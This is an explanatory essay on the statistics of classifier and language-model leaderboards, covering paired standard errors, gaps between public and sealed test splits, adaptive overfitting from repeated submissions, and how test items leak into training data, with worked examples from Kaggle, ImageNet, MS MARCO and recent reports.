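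The formula for separate tests does not account for how often two models disagree. If they scored 87% and 85%, it would give their difference a standard error of 2.5 points. The paired standard error is 1.6 points with 40 disagreements and 0.7 with eight. Because the correct error depends on which two models are compared, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that a leaderboard cannot in general give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison. Readers need the item-by-item answers, or at least b and c for neighboring models.

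*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A sealed set of 45 queries

The MS MARCO leaderboard for search engines is an older example of how little a small sealed set can establish. Entrants submitted web documents ranked by relevance to each query, and the main score rewarded placing a relevant document near the top. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, noted that announcements of a new best entry almost never included a significance test.

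The public score used 5,793 queries, and every entry also included rankings for 45 others that didn't count toward it. In *MS MARCO*, the organizers, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), tested how stable the order of entries was on each set by bootstrapping. They drew the same number of queries at random from the original set, allowing repeats, ranked the entries again, and did this 1,000 times.

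On the public queries, the top entry came first in 91% of the trials and never fell below third. On the 45 private queries, its position varied much more and averaged third or fourth, depending on the scoring measure. All else equal, chance errors are about 11 times as large on 45 queries as on 5,793, so wide variation is expected.

Craswell and colleagues doubted that the top entry fell because its developers had tuned it to the public queries. Its institution had submitted only two entries, while the three busiest institutions had submitted 12, 11 and 7. An entry that owed its place to overfitting would also probably not have stayed near the top five of about forty. They acknowledged that groups could still overfit collectively by borrowing ideas that had worked on the public queries.

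The labels also affected the entry's rank. When the organizers scored the same 45 queries with more thorough relevance judgments, the entry's average position fell further, to fifth or sixth. The choice of queries can't explain this drop, because the queries hadn't changed. Some rival entries may have trained on similar judgments from the year before.

Forty-five queries are too few to distinguish no overfitting from a modest amount. A classifier that scores 85% on 45 sealed items has a standard error of 5.3 points on that score alone, so even a 10-point gap between public and sealed accuracy could be due to chance.

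### Subtracting the difficulty of the sealed split

More items reduce chance error but don't correct for a difference in difficulty. Jev scored 99.0% on JevBench's standard tier and 74.1% on the hard tier. If a public split contained 25% hard items and a sealed split 56%, with standard items making up the rest, Jev would score about 93% and 85%, the same as Model A's row, without any tuning or leakage.

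Reference models, which nobody tuned for the leaderboard, make it possible to measure this effect. A model's gap is the sum of three parts:

gap = loss from harder items + inflation of the public score + chance error

Inflation here covers both adaptive overfitting and leakage. For the reference models it should be zero, and their individual chance errors largely cancel when the evaluator averages over many of them. Their average gap therefore estimates the loss from harder items. Subtracting it leaves the excess gap:

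excess gap = the model's gap − average gap of the reference models

Suppose Model A's accuracy is 8 points lower on the sealed test than on the public one, and the reference models lose 5 points on average. Harder items account for 5 points of Model A's drop, so its excess gap is 8 − 5 = 3 points.

The remaining 3 points, the part of the gap that might count against the developer, are within the range of chance. With 400 items per split, Model A's own gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, so an excess of 3 points is only 1.4 standard errors. The full gap of 8 points is far outside that range. Each split would need about 820 items for a 3-point excess to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Item-by-item answers would lower that number somewhat, because items that are unusually hard for Model A tend to be hard for the reference models too, so some of the chance variation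 cancels out.

The subtraction is valid only if the reference models were not exposed to either split and lose as many points on harder items as the tested model does, but either condition can fail.

### Reference models that have seen the test

If the reference models had trained on some of the public items and gained 2 points of public accuracy, their average gap would be 7 points instead of 5, and Model A's excess would shrink from 3 points to 1. Contaminated references thus make the tested model's inflation look smaller. If the reference models had trained on sealed items, their gap would be too small, and an uncontaminated model's public accuracy could appear inflated.

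In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) built a statistical test for language models on the same principle. They checked their 20 reference models, all from reputable developers, by testing each against the rest. Three had inflated scores on at least one benchmark, by 3 to 8 points, when compared with newly generated items of the same kind. They dropped one of the three and kept the other two, accepting that their test would miss some inflation in return for fewer false alarms.

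The 21 stock models that the Jev Decision Index uses to rescale its private scores could also serve as references. But their developers have access to the index's public benchmarks, so each model would need the same check.

### Test sets made again from scratch

The classic evidence on how models respond to a harder test comes from image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, tuning their models on the original test images, so many people expected overfitting. The team followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources.

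Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could not explain these drops, since the 95% range for a score on the new ImageNet set was at most about 1 point either way. The order of the models hardly changed, and none of the 15 models in the paper's summary moved more than three places.

Recht and colleagues argued that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy on new images, because later models lost less than earlier ones. Later models came from more years of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have inflated their scores most and made them lose most. Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each additional point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1. The team acknowledged that they would see the same pattern if years of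 tuning had inflated every model's score equally.

The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and showed how easily that can happen. For ImageNet, at least ten paid annotators had judged whether each candidate image showed the object. The team built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of candidates, using different rules about how many annotators had to select an image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the easiest set and 12 points lower on the hardest.

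The hardest of the three ImageNet-v2 test sets was the one meant to match the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was harder. The share of annotators who select an image is a noisy measure of how clearly the image fits its label when only about ten people look at it. Most candidate images from the photo site Flickr were less clear than those in ImageNet, which had already been through a selection. A Flickr image with a high share was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same share to have got it by chance. The researchers compare this to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins are still fair, even though their record is the same as that of two-headed coins.

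Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators. The average share was now 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones, which were supposed to match them. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The correction also weakened the earlier argument against overfitting. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test now corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so later models no longer had a clear advantage on new images. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, other differences between the images, or further bias in the selection.

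An evaluator who picks sealed items to match the public ones on a noisy measure, such as agreement among three annotators, can make the same mistake. Collecting all the items and then dividing them at random avoids it, because the two splits differ in difficulty only by chance. Recht and colleagues would have preferred to test models on a hidden split made this way, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

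### Reference models of a different strength

The CIFAR-10 results also show how the simple excess gap can be misleading. Weak models lost far more points than strong ones, so a weak model compared with strong reference models would seem to have an inflated public score.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Give every item a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and let the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier of skill s has accuracy

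accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A harder test has a higher μ. If σ stays the same, every classifier moves the same distance down the curve, but that distance is worth few percentage points near 100% and many in the middle.

Moving every model's accuracy the same distance down the curve fits the CIFAR-10 results very well. The last column of this table shows each model's accuracy on the original test after a shift of 0.45 standard deviations.

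| Model | Original test | New test | Gap | New accuracy predicted by a shift of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 85.6% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 73.0% |

With ResNet-110 as the reference, cuda-convnet would have an excess gap of 2.7 points and PyramidNet would have one of −5.4 points. Neither number measures overfitting, because a single change in difficulty accounts for all five gaps.

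The same calculation changes the conclusion about Model A. Each row below gives the public accuracy expected of a model with 85% on the sealed split, if the reference models lose exactly 5 points.

| Reference models, public | Reference models, sealed | Expected public accuracy of Model A | Excess over its actual 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 88.2% | 4.8 points |
| 90% | 85% | 90.0% | 3.0 points |
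| 98% | 93% | 94.7% | −1.7 points |

Model A's public score is suspiciously high when judged against the weak references, but a little lower than expected against the strong ones. Simple subtraction gives 3 points in every case, which is right only when the references are about as accurate as the tested model.

Dekoninck and colleagues deal with this by fitting a smooth curve through the reference models' pairs of scores, which avoids assuming a bell curve. The curve converts a model's score on the comparison test into an expected score on the original benchmark. In their illustration, a model with 60% on the comparison test should score 37% on the original but actually scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. They checked the method on 61 models they had deliberately trained on half of a benchmark's items or on rephrased versions of them. The method flagged 98% of these models, and its estimates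 closely followed the true inflation, which they measured using the other half.

A curve cannot correct for difficulty that affects one model more than the others. When Dekoninck and colleagues used a multiple-choice math test for comparison, the score of Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, seemed inflated by 39 points on a set of math problems. They suspected the gap was harmless and arose because the original problems let the model write out its reasoning, while the multiple-choice test required an immediate answer. Software for Laya, a decision model, cuts off everything after 512 tokens. If the sealed tickets were longer than the public ones, Laya would lose more points than reference models that read the whole text, and its excess gap would look like overfitting.

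## How repeated submissions inflate the public score

Part of the gap between public and sealed accuracy may remain after an evaluator has allowed for chance and for harder sealed items, possibly because the developer used the public scores to build the model. Suppose the developer of a ticket classifier rewrites the description of the "billing" option, and accuracy on the public split rises from 85% to 85.5%. The developer keeps the new wording and continues trying changes, keeping each one only if the score rises again. Some of the changes help on all tickets, while others happen to suit a few public items. Both kinds raise the public score, so both stay in the model, even if the developer never looks at a test item.

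### Picking the best of many equal models

In the simplest case, a developer only chooses among existing models. Suppose the developer tests 100 models on the same 400 public items, and each model has a true accuracy of 85%. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors, or 4.5 points, above the true accuracy. The top-scoring model therefore scores about 89.5%.

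The table gives this excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and items.

| Models tried | 400 items | 4,000 items | 40,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Trying more models raises the excess slowly, and adding items shrinks it much faster.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) distinguishes the best score in a group of classifiers from the accuracy of the best classifier. Testing enough coin-flip classifiers can produce a high score by chance, which anyone who confuses the two could mistake for evidence that coin-flipping is a good method. According to the paper, simple calculations tend to overestimate the bias in the best score.

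One reason is that real models resemble each other, so their scores rise and fall together and there is less luck to choose from. For 100 equally accurate models, the excess is roughly

excess = 2.5 × standard error × √(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers. With r at 0.75, two models that are each 85% accurate disagree on about 25 of the 400 items, compared with about 100 if their mistakes were independent. The excess is then 2.2 points instead of 4.5.

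### Building on earlier scores

A developer who combines successful changes can inflate the score more than one who keeps only the best change. Suppose each of twelve changes alters the answers to a different set of eight public items, and none affects long-run accuracy. Each altered answer is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Keeping only the best change would inflate the score by about 1 point. Keeping every change that raised the score would inflate it by about 3.3 points, because this selects the highest-scoring of the 4,096 possible combinations of changes.

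Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far an entrant could take this in a competition with yes/no answers:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored 50% or more.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

With 4,000 public items and 1,000 random sets, the kept sets beat 50% by only about 0.6 points on average. The best single random set would score less than 53% on the public items, but the majority vote combines the kept sets' small advantages and would score about 61%. On new items, the majority vote would be right only half the time.

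Blum and Hardt proved that this attack can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public items. Submitting 100 times as often therefore inflates the score 10 times as much, until the score approaches 100%. If someone only picks the best of several independent models, going from 10 models to 1,000 roughly doubles the inflation.

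The usual guarantee for test scores does not cover the majority vote. For k classifiers that the entrant fixes before seeing any score, it is

chance that any score is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, this bound gives a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 points of the true accuracy. The vote's score is wrong by about 11 points. The bound doesn't cover the vote, because the entrant built it using scores from the same 4,000 items. With different items, the entrant would have kept different sets and submitted a different vote. A valid guarantee would have to cover every vote the entrant might have submitted, and 1,000 decisions to keep or drop a set allow up to 2^1000 different votes.

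At the time, Kaggle's main defense on the public leaderboard was to limit how often entrants could submit. It also rounded scores, but only to five decimal places. The attack works with any rounding finer than about 1/√n, where n is the number of items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points.

### How the Ladder decides when to release a score

Estimating the accuracy of every submission is more than a leaderboard needs. Blum and Hardt set themselves an easier task, which is to show roughly how accurate an entrant's best submission so far is. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a step size that the evaluator chooses in advance. When a submission arrives, the evaluator computes its accuracy and follows one of two rules:

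- If the accuracy exceeds the displayed best by more than one step, display the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest step.
- Otherwise, display the old best again.

If the step is 1 point and the displayed best is 86%, an entrant whose model scores 86.8% sees 86% again, just as they would if it had scored 60%. A model that scores 87.3% changes the display to 87%.

The display can rise only about 100 times with a 1-point step, however many models the entrant submits. This limits how many different sequences of replies an entrant can receive, and so how many different models those replies can lead to. The usual guarantee can then cover all of them. With a suitable step size, the difference between the displayed best and the true accuracy of the best submission is, with high probability, at most a constant times

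(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than this limit, so a better one may be possible.

The Ladder's guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, even the best step size guarantees only an error below about 22 points. The Ladder did much better than this bound in a simulated attack with 4,000 public labels. Its displayed score stayed within the range expected by chance from the same number of random submissions, while the ordinary leaderboard's score was strongly inflated.

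Blum and Hardt used a version that needs no fixed step. It displays a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. The required lead is therefore smaller when the two submissions give similar answers.

The drawback of the Ladder is that developers don't see small improvements, even real ones. To test how much this matters, Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private items. The ranking hardly changed. The contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed there.

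The Ladder also requires the evaluator to keep the public answers secret. A developer who can download a leaderboard's public split with its answers can score a thousand versions of a classifier without submitting any of them, and can see which items each version got wrong.

### What 120 Kaggle competitions show

In theory the inflation can be large, but most entrants are trying to build a good model rather than attack the leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured the inflation in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits the test items at random into public and private sets, so the public score minus the private score measures adaptive overfitting more directly than a comparison with a newly collected test, which may be harder.

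The team looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Across all submissions in a competition, average public and private accuracy mostly differed by less than 2 points, in both directions about equally. The team then examined the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the largest difference was about 1 point. Private accuracy was higher in one of these four.

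Five competitions had larger average differences, and all five had unusual test sets:

| Competition | Problem with the test set |
|---|---|
| 12598 (robot surface detection) | the split was not random |
| 3641 (brain recordings) | about 4,000 items from only seven people |
| 12681 | 90 public items |
| 12349 | 209 private items |
| 5903 | 100 private items |

Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions.

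A stricter statistical test found signs of mild overfitting. In the four largest competitions, gaps between public and sealed accuracy that were too large to be due to chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among each team's first attempts. Tuning to the public items would produce this pattern. But with hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and these gaps were too small to affect which submissions ranked near the top.

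These results are strong evidence about large tests but weak evidence about small ones. The competition with the most submissions had 35,247 of them and 249,344 public items. Even if all those submissions had been equally good and independent, the best would have gained at most about 0.4 points by luck. The majority-vote attack could have gained about 8 points with as many submissions, so the study does suggest that ordinary entrants do nothing comparable. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting, while JevBench 1.2 has 534.

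### Why ordinary developers overfit less than an attacker

Blum and Hardt suggested one explanation. A developer who switches to a new model only when it clearly beats the old one in effect follows the Ladder's rule, and ignores most of the small differences that an attacker would exploit.

Similarity between models can also limit how much repeated submissions inflate the public score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that modern image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and showed in theory and in experiments that this lets a test set be reused more before models overfit to it. Better models also tend to be more alike, so overfitting can become harder as developers adopt them. Many decision models share the same underlying weights, so similarity probably limits overfitting on their leaderboards too. The paper left open whether the finding extends beyond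 images.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines AI agents that repeatedly train models and check them on one validation set. It connects how little the agents overfit with compression. If a short text can describe an agent's result, that text can hold little information about the quirks of individual validation items. The Ladder's proof relies on a similar count of the information its replies can carry.

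Overfitting from repeated submissions may also depend on the number of classes. Roelofs and colleagues cite theoretical work on how having more classes reduces it. Yes/no questions, which decision models often answer, have only two classes, so they would be the most prone to it.

### Larger differences in later competitions

Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, covered Kaggle competitions up to 2025 and found an average difference of 5 to 10% between public and private scores. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 result. They divided each difference by the range of public scores in the competition and ignored its direction, so the figure includes chance and differences in difficulty. If public scores ran from 50% to 90%, a difference of 5 to 10% of the range would be 2 to 4 points of accuracy.

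Some of the largest differences between public and private scores had causes other than repeated submission. A contest to classify brain tumors from MRI scans had only about 310 samples, and the scores were hardly better than random. The trading firm Optiver ran a contest in forecasting rather than classification, and its private score came from stock prices recorded after entries had closed, so the market may have changed.

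In the M5 contest, which asked for forecasts of Walmart's sales, both tuning to the public score and a change in the data affected the final ranking. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved the public score and sales had risen in June in earlier years. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, and teams that had left out the multiplier gained 1,000 to 5,000 places.

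### Three cases with small test sets

In three reports from 2026, public scores failed to predict hidden ones. None of the reports is about small classifiers, but their tests are closer in size to those on classifier leaderboards.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a contest for AI agents that maintain industrial equipment. One track tested how well the agents planned, and the other tested how well they carried out a plan. Each team could submit up to 50 times and saw its score on 11 development tasks. The organizers then ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden tasks.

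| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Mean change | −11.30 | −1.40 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The team with the highest public score in execution fell from 72.73 on the public test to 45.45 on the hidden one, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. The public leader still won the contest overall, because the final formula gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones.

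With only 11 tasks, even changes this large can be due to chance. The leader fell 27 points, from eight tasks solved to five, but the standard error of that gap is about 20 points. Thirteen entries are also too few to establish Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, since the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.6 to 0.5.

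Harder hidden tasks may explain most of the fall in planning scores. One entry whose code matched the organizers' starter template fell from 72.73 to 54.55, a larger drop than average, although its developer had apparently tuned it very little. But this is only one entry, and the organizers did not report results for a set of untuned reference systems.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Harsh Patel, 2026) lists the public and private scores of seven submissions to a Kaggle contest in which entrants trained a language model to solve reasoning puzzles. The best public score, 0.856, came from a reference model Patel had benchmarked, but its private score, 0.832, was the second lowest of the seven. His best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored only 0.844 in public, and he would have discarded it if he had chosen by public score.

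Harsh Patel attributed the reference model's drop to overfitting, but chance could also explain it. The contest had about 500 hidden problems, and every score he lists is a multiple of 0.004, which suggests 250 problems in each split. If so, the reference model solved 214 public problems and 208 private ones, and the gap of 2.4 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.2. The case does show that a few hundred problems are too few to identify the best of several similar models. Patel also describes entrants discussing a default answer for one type of puzzle. This default raised the public score and lowered the private one, which is a clearer example of tuning to the public problems.

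The most detailed evidence comes from a contest to measure muscles in ultrasound images. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) describes an entry that estimated angles, lengths and thicknesses rather than classifying images. The public split had 103 images and the private split had 206. The score was an average error, so lower was better.

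Kooklan collected 65 pairs of submissions that differed in one change and compared the effect of each change on the two splits. In 45 pairs, a change that helped or hurt on the public images did the same on the private ones. The size of the effect made a large difference:

| Changes | Same direction on both splits |
|---|---|
| Public effect of 0.01 or more | 23 of 29 |
| Public effect below 0.003 | 12 of 21 |
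| Late corrections, of any size | 9 of 20 |

The late corrections did no better than chance. Those in the final entry improved its public score by 0.00921 (about 4%), from 0.24843 to 0.23922, and worsened its private score by 0.00025. The tuning made the public score look better but did almost no harm to the system itself.

Kooklan estimated that a change had to move the public score by at least 0.011 to 0.017 to stand out from chance, but most of the late corrections moved it by only 0.002 to 0.004. Larger effects could also mislead, as when Kooklan rejected two newer models because their public scores were worse by 0.009 and 0.014, though both improved the private score. These results come from one entrant's related submissions, so the thresholds do not carry over to other contests. Selecting submissions by a noisy score should produce this pattern of small gains that do not last.

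*KohakuRAG* (2026) reports that in a question-answering contest with 66 teams, 65% scored lower in private than in public, and teams with higher public scores tended to fall further. Tuning to the public score could explain this, but the public leaders would also include more teams that had been lucky, and their scores would tend to fall even if nobody had tuned anything.

### When the inflation is large

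The number of public items matters most, because it determines how much scores vary by chance. The number of submissions matters less if the models are similar, and more if the developer builds each one on what worked in the last.

Detailed feedback makes it easier to combine lucky results. A leaderboard that reports only a new best score gives no score for most submissions, while one that reports several scores reveals more. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adapts the majority-vote attack to a leaderboard that scores entries under different weightings, so that different random predictors can score best. With 36 dimensions in the weighting, the feedback could reveal the lucky fluctuations in all 4,095 predictors' scores, and the attacker could combine the predictors in one final submission. Separate accuracies for each tier, like those on JevBench, are useful to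 buyers but also give developers more to tune to.

Automated search makes far more attempts than a person would. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes AI agents that enter past Kaggle competitions and use one validation set both to guide their search and to choose the final model. Overfitting grows as the search gets longer. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, choosing the final model by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of competitions in which the agents won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain overstates the effect of overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors models that scored well on the test by luck.

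Scores on a sealed split can become inflated in the same way if the evaluator keeps reporting them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

Model A, the invented classifier, has an excess gap of 3 points. By these calculations, with 400 public items and a true accuracy of about 90% on them, picking the best of about 27 equally good, independent versions would be enough to produce that excess. If the versions were similar, with a correlation of 0.75, it would take nearly 20,000 versions. A developer who kept and combined small improvements could get there in far fewer attempts, so judging the excess from the number of versions tried also requires knowing how the developer used the scores.

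## How test items get into a model's training data

Leakage can inflate the public score too, because a model can answer test items from its training data from memory. Memory helps only where the model would otherwise be wrong, which limits the points it can add:

inflation = share of items leaked × error rate without leakage × share of those errors that memory corrects

Without inflation, Model A should score about 90% on the public split and get about 10% of the items wrong. Leaked items could explain its excess gap of 3 points only if they made up at least 30% of the public split, or 60% if memorization corrected only half of the errors on them. Developers can train on that many test items by accident.

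### Public text in pretraining

Most decision models start from an open language model that another company has trained on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers call this stage pretraining. Any benchmark on the web can end up in the collection, sometimes with its answers, and the developer of a small classifier usually has no way to check.

A leak into a base model's training data raises public accuracy for every model built on that base but does not change sealed accuracy. In *One Offset, Many Models*, Dang and Ngo (2026) audited 31 decision models from 26 groups, 13 of which are versions of Qwen3.5-4B. If Qwen3.5-4B had memorized public items, all 13 could benefit. Their ranking relative to each other might hardly change, but they would gain on models with a different base. The excess gap would not reveal this inflation if the reference models were also built on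 Qwen3.5-4B and shared it.

### Test portions mixed into fine-tuning

Developers turn a base model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labeled examples. Many take these examples from public datasets, which usually come with training and test portions. A developer who loads every available file trains on the test items too.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters, describes finding test items in the classifier's training data. Before reporting any outside results, the team searched that data for the texts in PL-Guard, a public benchmark that had looked like an ideal outside test, and found 899 of the 900. It also found 765 of the 900 texts from a harder, adversarial version of the benchmark. Both sets had entered the training data as ordinary sources, with "test"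 in their names.

The classifier had a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.997 on PL-Guard. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts found. On four public benchmarks from which the team had removed any matching items, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. Those benchmarks test different things, so the difference doesn't measure the leak. The classifier was also no less accurate on the adversarial texts, which should be harder, and this was a better clue to the leak. The team excluded PL-Guard from its claims.

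This route produces the clearest excess gap. One model's public accuracy rises sharply while its sealed accuracy barely changes, and the reference models show no similar pattern.

### Synthetic data modeled on public items

Developers also train on examples that a large language model has written or labeled. If they show the language model public test items and ask for similar ones, the new examples can contain information about the test without repeating any of its sentences.

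The main benchmark in the *Baszta* report, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 Polish prompts, nearly all requests for help with a crime, phrased as commands. Most of the team's training data consisted of statements, so the team generated 812 training prompts in the benchmark's style. A search for exact copies of benchmark items in the training data found none, but the model was still trained on prompts that resembled the test. The team also chose its best model by its score on that benchmark, as the report acknowledges.

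Training on synthetic examples that imitate the style of the public items raises accuracy on both splits if the sealed items share that style, so the gap between public and sealed accuracy may look normal. The higher scores are misleading if real inputs don't have that style. Synthetic examples that paraphrase particular public items would raise the public score more than the sealed one.

Labels alone seem to transfer less. Dang and Ngo trained a model on 32,000 items from tasks outside their benchmarks, using the answer probabilities of a strong decision model, H2O-Lightning-4B, as labels, and compared it with a model trained on the correct answers. The model trained on probabilities did better on some benchmarks, but not on the ones where H2O-Lightning-4B stood out. This was a single training run, and a labeling model might pass on more if the items were paraphrases of test items.

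### Near-duplicates across a split

Randomly splitting a dataset can leak test content into the training data when the dataset contains repeated or closely related texts. For example, one copy of a complaint, or one of two questions about the same ticket, can end up in the training data while the other is in a test split. If the training data, the public split and the sealed split all come from one such pool, accuracy rises on both splits and the gap between them stays near zero, so comparing the two scores cannot reveal the leak.

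*Our Own Jev* (2026) describes judge models of the same type as Jev and a test on 200 held-out sessions. A check found that 56 of these sessions overlapped with the training records. Half had appeared in an earlier training set, and the other half had the same text as a different training session. The trained judges were 1.5 to 3.8 points less accurate on the remaining 144 sessions than on all 200.

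The overlapping sessions were easier, and that alone can account for the trained judges' whole loss in accuracy when the overlap is dropped, without any leakage. An untrained model that had never seen the sessions also did better on the overlapping ones. By one measure, it was right on 83.9% of them and 68.1% of the rest. Dropping the overlap would therefore lower its accuracy by about 4.4 points, at least as much as the trained judges lost.

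### Which routes matter most for a small classifier

| Route | Public accuracy | Sealed accuracy | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark text in pretraining | rises for every model with that base | unchanged | hidden if reference models share the base |
| Test portion in fine-tuning data | rises sharply for one model | nearly unchanged | large |
| Synthetic data modeled on public items | rises | rises if the style is the same | small or none |
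| Near-duplicates across a split | rises | rises if both splits come from one pool | none |

For a small model with a narrow task, the fine-tuning data is the main concern. In pretraining, a test item may appear a few times among trillions of words, often in a different format. In fine-tuning, the same item is one of a few thousand examples, and the model trains on it several times with the correct answer attached. Bad splits between training and test data are probably the next concern, because a company that builds a test from its own tickets usually has to draw both sets from the same pool.

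Training on related public data seems to matter less. Dang and Ngo added 4,675 training items from 11 of the benchmark families they tested on, after checking that no item shared 13 consecutive words with a test item. The resulting model's gain over its base was within 1.5 points of the gain of a model trained on a smaller mix of public data. Each result comes from one run.

### Small models trained on the test itself

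In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small models on public test items to find out how much memorizing them could raise the models' scores. They used HELM-lite, a set of ten tests from a Stanford leaderboard that publishes its items, scoring rules and code. Their six models were three sizes of BART, two of T5, and GPT-2, all older language models with 23 to 220 million parameters. They trained some of these models for as many as 100 passes through the test items.

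In one series of runs, each model was trained on a single test and then evaluated on all ten. A BART model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard. The same BART model scored below 3% on the other nine tests. Even the smallest BART model scored 87.2% on the test it was trained on, and no more than 2.3% on any other.

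In another series, each model was trained on nine of the ten tests and then scored on all ten. The table shows results for the 69-million-parameter BART. The third column gives its scores from the run that left out OpenBookQA, a science test, on which it scored 0%. The last column gives its score on each test from the run that left out that test.

| Test | Best leaderboard model, May 2025 | BART, test in training data | BART, test left out |
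|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9 | 88.5 | 8.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3 | 86.5 | 0.4 |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 80.4 | 97.8 | 0.1 |
| WMT-2014 (translation) | 26.2 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 95.6 | 98.0 | 0.2 |
| MATH (harder math) | 92.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (questions with a source text) | 82.9 | 99.4 | 9.6 |
| NQ-Closed (questions without one) | 50.2 | 99.8 | 14.9 |

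A classifier trained on leaked test items would do better on sealed items than the near-zero scores suggest. GPT-2 and the larger T5 scored 27.2% and 23.4% on MMLU when it was left out of training, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. BART scored 8.8%, probably because it often failed to name a valid option. A classifier that only chooses among permitted answers can't fail this way. The tests left out were also different tasks from the ones in training, whereas a sealed split normally contains new items for the same task.

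A test's questions can get into the training data through a related test, even when the test itself is left out. NQ-Closed and NQ-Open both come from the Natural Questions collection. When the training data included NQ-Open but not NQ-Closed, the largest and smallest BART models scored 71.4% and 73.5% on NQ-Closed, more than 20 points above the best leaderboard model, probably because they had learned answers to the same questions from NQ-Open. The middle-sized BART scored only 14.9%, so overlap doesn't help every model equally.

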